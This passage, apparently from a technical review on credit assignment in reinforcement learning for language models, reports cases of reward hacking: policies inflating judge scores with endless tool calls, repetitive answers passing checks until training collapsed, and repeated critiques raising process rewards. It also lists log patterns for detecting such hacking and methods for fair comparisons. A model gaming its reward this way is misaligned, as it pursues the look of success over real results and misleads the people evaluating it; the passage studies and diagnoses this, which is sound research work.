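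A stronger judge didn't solve the problem in a longer task. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored each turn, while the outcome score came from comparisons with the real trailers and, on some tasks, from Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Training | Outcome score | Tool calls | Attempts cut off by a limit |
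|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61 | 1.5% |
| Outcome only | 0.413 | 52 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores, fixed weight | 0.334 | 166 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 0.447 | 100 | 6.2% |

In the fixed-weight run, the judge's scores rewarded inspecting footage and calling tools, and the policy kept doing both until it ran out of budget. Adding up scores can't explain this failure, because the program compared each turn only with the same turn in other attempts and didn't add later scores to its credit. Turn scores were useful early on, and removing them between updates 20 and 30 kept much of the benefit. That benefit came mainly from the longest task type, where the score rose from 0.201 with outcome rewards to 0.293. On the other three types, the two methods scored about the same.

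### What to look for in the training log

In most of these runs the training reward kept rising, so a developer who watched only that number would have seen nothing wrong. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the warning sign a scissor curve, in which the training reward rises while an independent score falls. The other curves in the log help identify the cause.

| Pattern in the log | Likely fault |
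|---|---|
| More steps and longer responses, lower accuracy | Extra steps earn reward |
| Step count falls towards one or zero, step reward rises | Stopping early or saying nothing earns reward |
| More tool calls and more unfinished attempts | The judge rewards activity over results |
| Repetition appears among responses marked correct | The answer check accepts degenerate text |

The last pattern can ruin a run within a few steps. In a PURE run with doubled step rewards, wrong answers had been repetitive for a long time without harming training. At step 361, answers marked correct also started to become long and repetitive, and by step 365 training had collapsed. Developers should therefore log length and repetition separately for right and wrong answers. Giving repetitive answers no reward helped little, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed.

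Step scores can also reward repetition directly. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned process rewards for its critiques learned to repeat the same critique. Its process reward and response length rose while its outcome reward fell.

A lack of warning signs early in training doesn't prove that a reward is safe. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted known biases in a judge and compared its scores with those of a judge without them. The scores diverged at widely varying steps across runs, and in two settings they hadn't diverged by the end.

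### Designing a fair comparison

Even if a dense reward avoids these faults and beats the sparse baseline, the gain may have come from more computation, more tuning or luck.

Rollouts and judges use compute that could have gone to training the baseline for longer. Ma and colleagues trained their baseline on agent tasks for 188 steps instead of 150 to match the GPU hours of their method, FACTOR. FACTOR's lead shrank from 2.2 to 1.6 points on ALFWorld and from 2.4 to 1.8 on WebShop. About a quarter of the apparent gain therefore came from extra compute.

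**Tuning.** Trying more settings raises the best score even when the settings make no difference. If chance variation between runs has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the best of eight runs beats the best of two by 1.3 points on average. Both methods should get the same number of trials, and the developer should choose settings and checkpoints on separate validation problems. For PPO, the sparse trials should include $\lambda = 1$. Zhao and colleagues chose when to reduce the turn scores after seeing the fixed-weight run fail, and the outcome-only baseline had no equivalent adjustment.

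**Seeds.** A seed fixes the random choices in a training run. With the same 1.5-point variation and three seeds per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of 1.2 points. With 18 seeds per method, the standard error would fall to 0.5, and a 1-point gain would equal two standard errors. Evaluating one trained model several times, as Zhao and colleagues did, doesn't measure variation between training runs. Ma and colleagues trained with three seeds on three benchmarks, and FACTOR won all nine comparisons. If the methods were equally good and the comparisons independent, the chance of FACTOR winning all nine would be 1 in 512.

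The final score should come from something other than the training reward, such as an answer check, human raters or a different model. Two models from the same family, like the two Gemini judges, may miss the same errors.

**Placement.** The remaining question is whether the credit went to the right tokens. In the earlier four-sentence example, the total change in value was −0.2, and a developer can place that total in several ways:

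| Run | Rewards for the four sentences | If this run does as well as the dense reward |
|---|---|---|
| Dense reward | +0.1, −0.4, +0.1, 0 | – |
| All at the end | 0, 0, 0, −0.2 | Placement within the response didn't matter |
| Even split | −0.05 each | Earlier rewards were enough |
| Shuffled | 0, +0.1, −0.4, +0.1 | Uneven rewards were enough, wherever they fell |

The run with everything at the end is especially important when a dense reward also adds new feedback, as in Fine-Grained RLHF.

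The dense reward and the baseline it is compared with must also assign the same total credit. *ARCA* (2026) makes the token weights in a response of $T$ tokens add up to 1 and compares them with an even split of $1/T$ per token. Ordinary REINFORCE gives every token a weight of 1, so a 1,000-token response would have a total weight 1,000 times larger. Comparing against that would test the size of the update as well as how the credit is divided among tokens.

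A shuffling control keeps every credit value but moves it to a random position. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning with Immediate and Prospective Credit Assignment* (2026) uses this control and another that spreads a bonus for tool calls over the whole attempt. When Ma and colleagues shuffled credit between actions, FACTOR's success rate on ScienceWorld fell by 4.0 points, almost all of its 4.2-point lead over the baseline. Shuffling credit among the tokens within each action also lowered success on all three benchmarks.

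Pan, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization*, lowered the advantage of tokens whose probability changed when they reworded a question without changing its answer. Accuracy on AIME problems was 5.6 and 4.2 points higher than with GRPO for two model sizes. Because every correction lowers an advantage, the gain could have come from lowering advantages in general. However, a control that shuffled the same corrections into random positions did worse than the real method.

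Drawing new random weights is a looser control. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) draws them uniformly between 0 and 1. These weights average one half, so they also halve the typical update unless the program rescales them. In *Attention Illuminates LLM Reasoning* (2025), random credit brought little or no improvement over GRPO, while credit based on attention consistently helped.

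### How often published comparisons meet these standards

Zhang's survey includes an audit of what 42 papers on credit assignment reported:

| Reported in the paper | Papers out of 42 |
|---|---|
| Comparison with a matched whole-response or whole-attempt method | 40 |
| Ablation of the credit method | 39 |
| Fully matched model, data and budget | 19 |
| Extra cost of the method as a number | 21 |
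| Repeated training runs | 10 |
| No measure of uncertainty | 21 |

Ten of the 42 papers repeated training, so at most ten can have combined repeated training with a fully matched comparison. Another seven repeated only the evaluation. Repeated training was less common in work on reasoning (1 of 15 papers) than in work on agents and multi-agent systems (9 of 27).

Many of the audited papers include ablations, but removing a method's credit component shows only that the component matters, not that it credits the right tokens. The audit doesn't separately count controls that split credit evenly or shuffle it. The 42 papers also aren't a random sample, and Zhang stresses that a missing entry doesn't mean a method fails. Zhang's proposed checklist for future papers requires either the same compute budget for the baseline or an explicit comparison of compute, but only recommends a measure of variance,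 such as the spread over at least three seeds.
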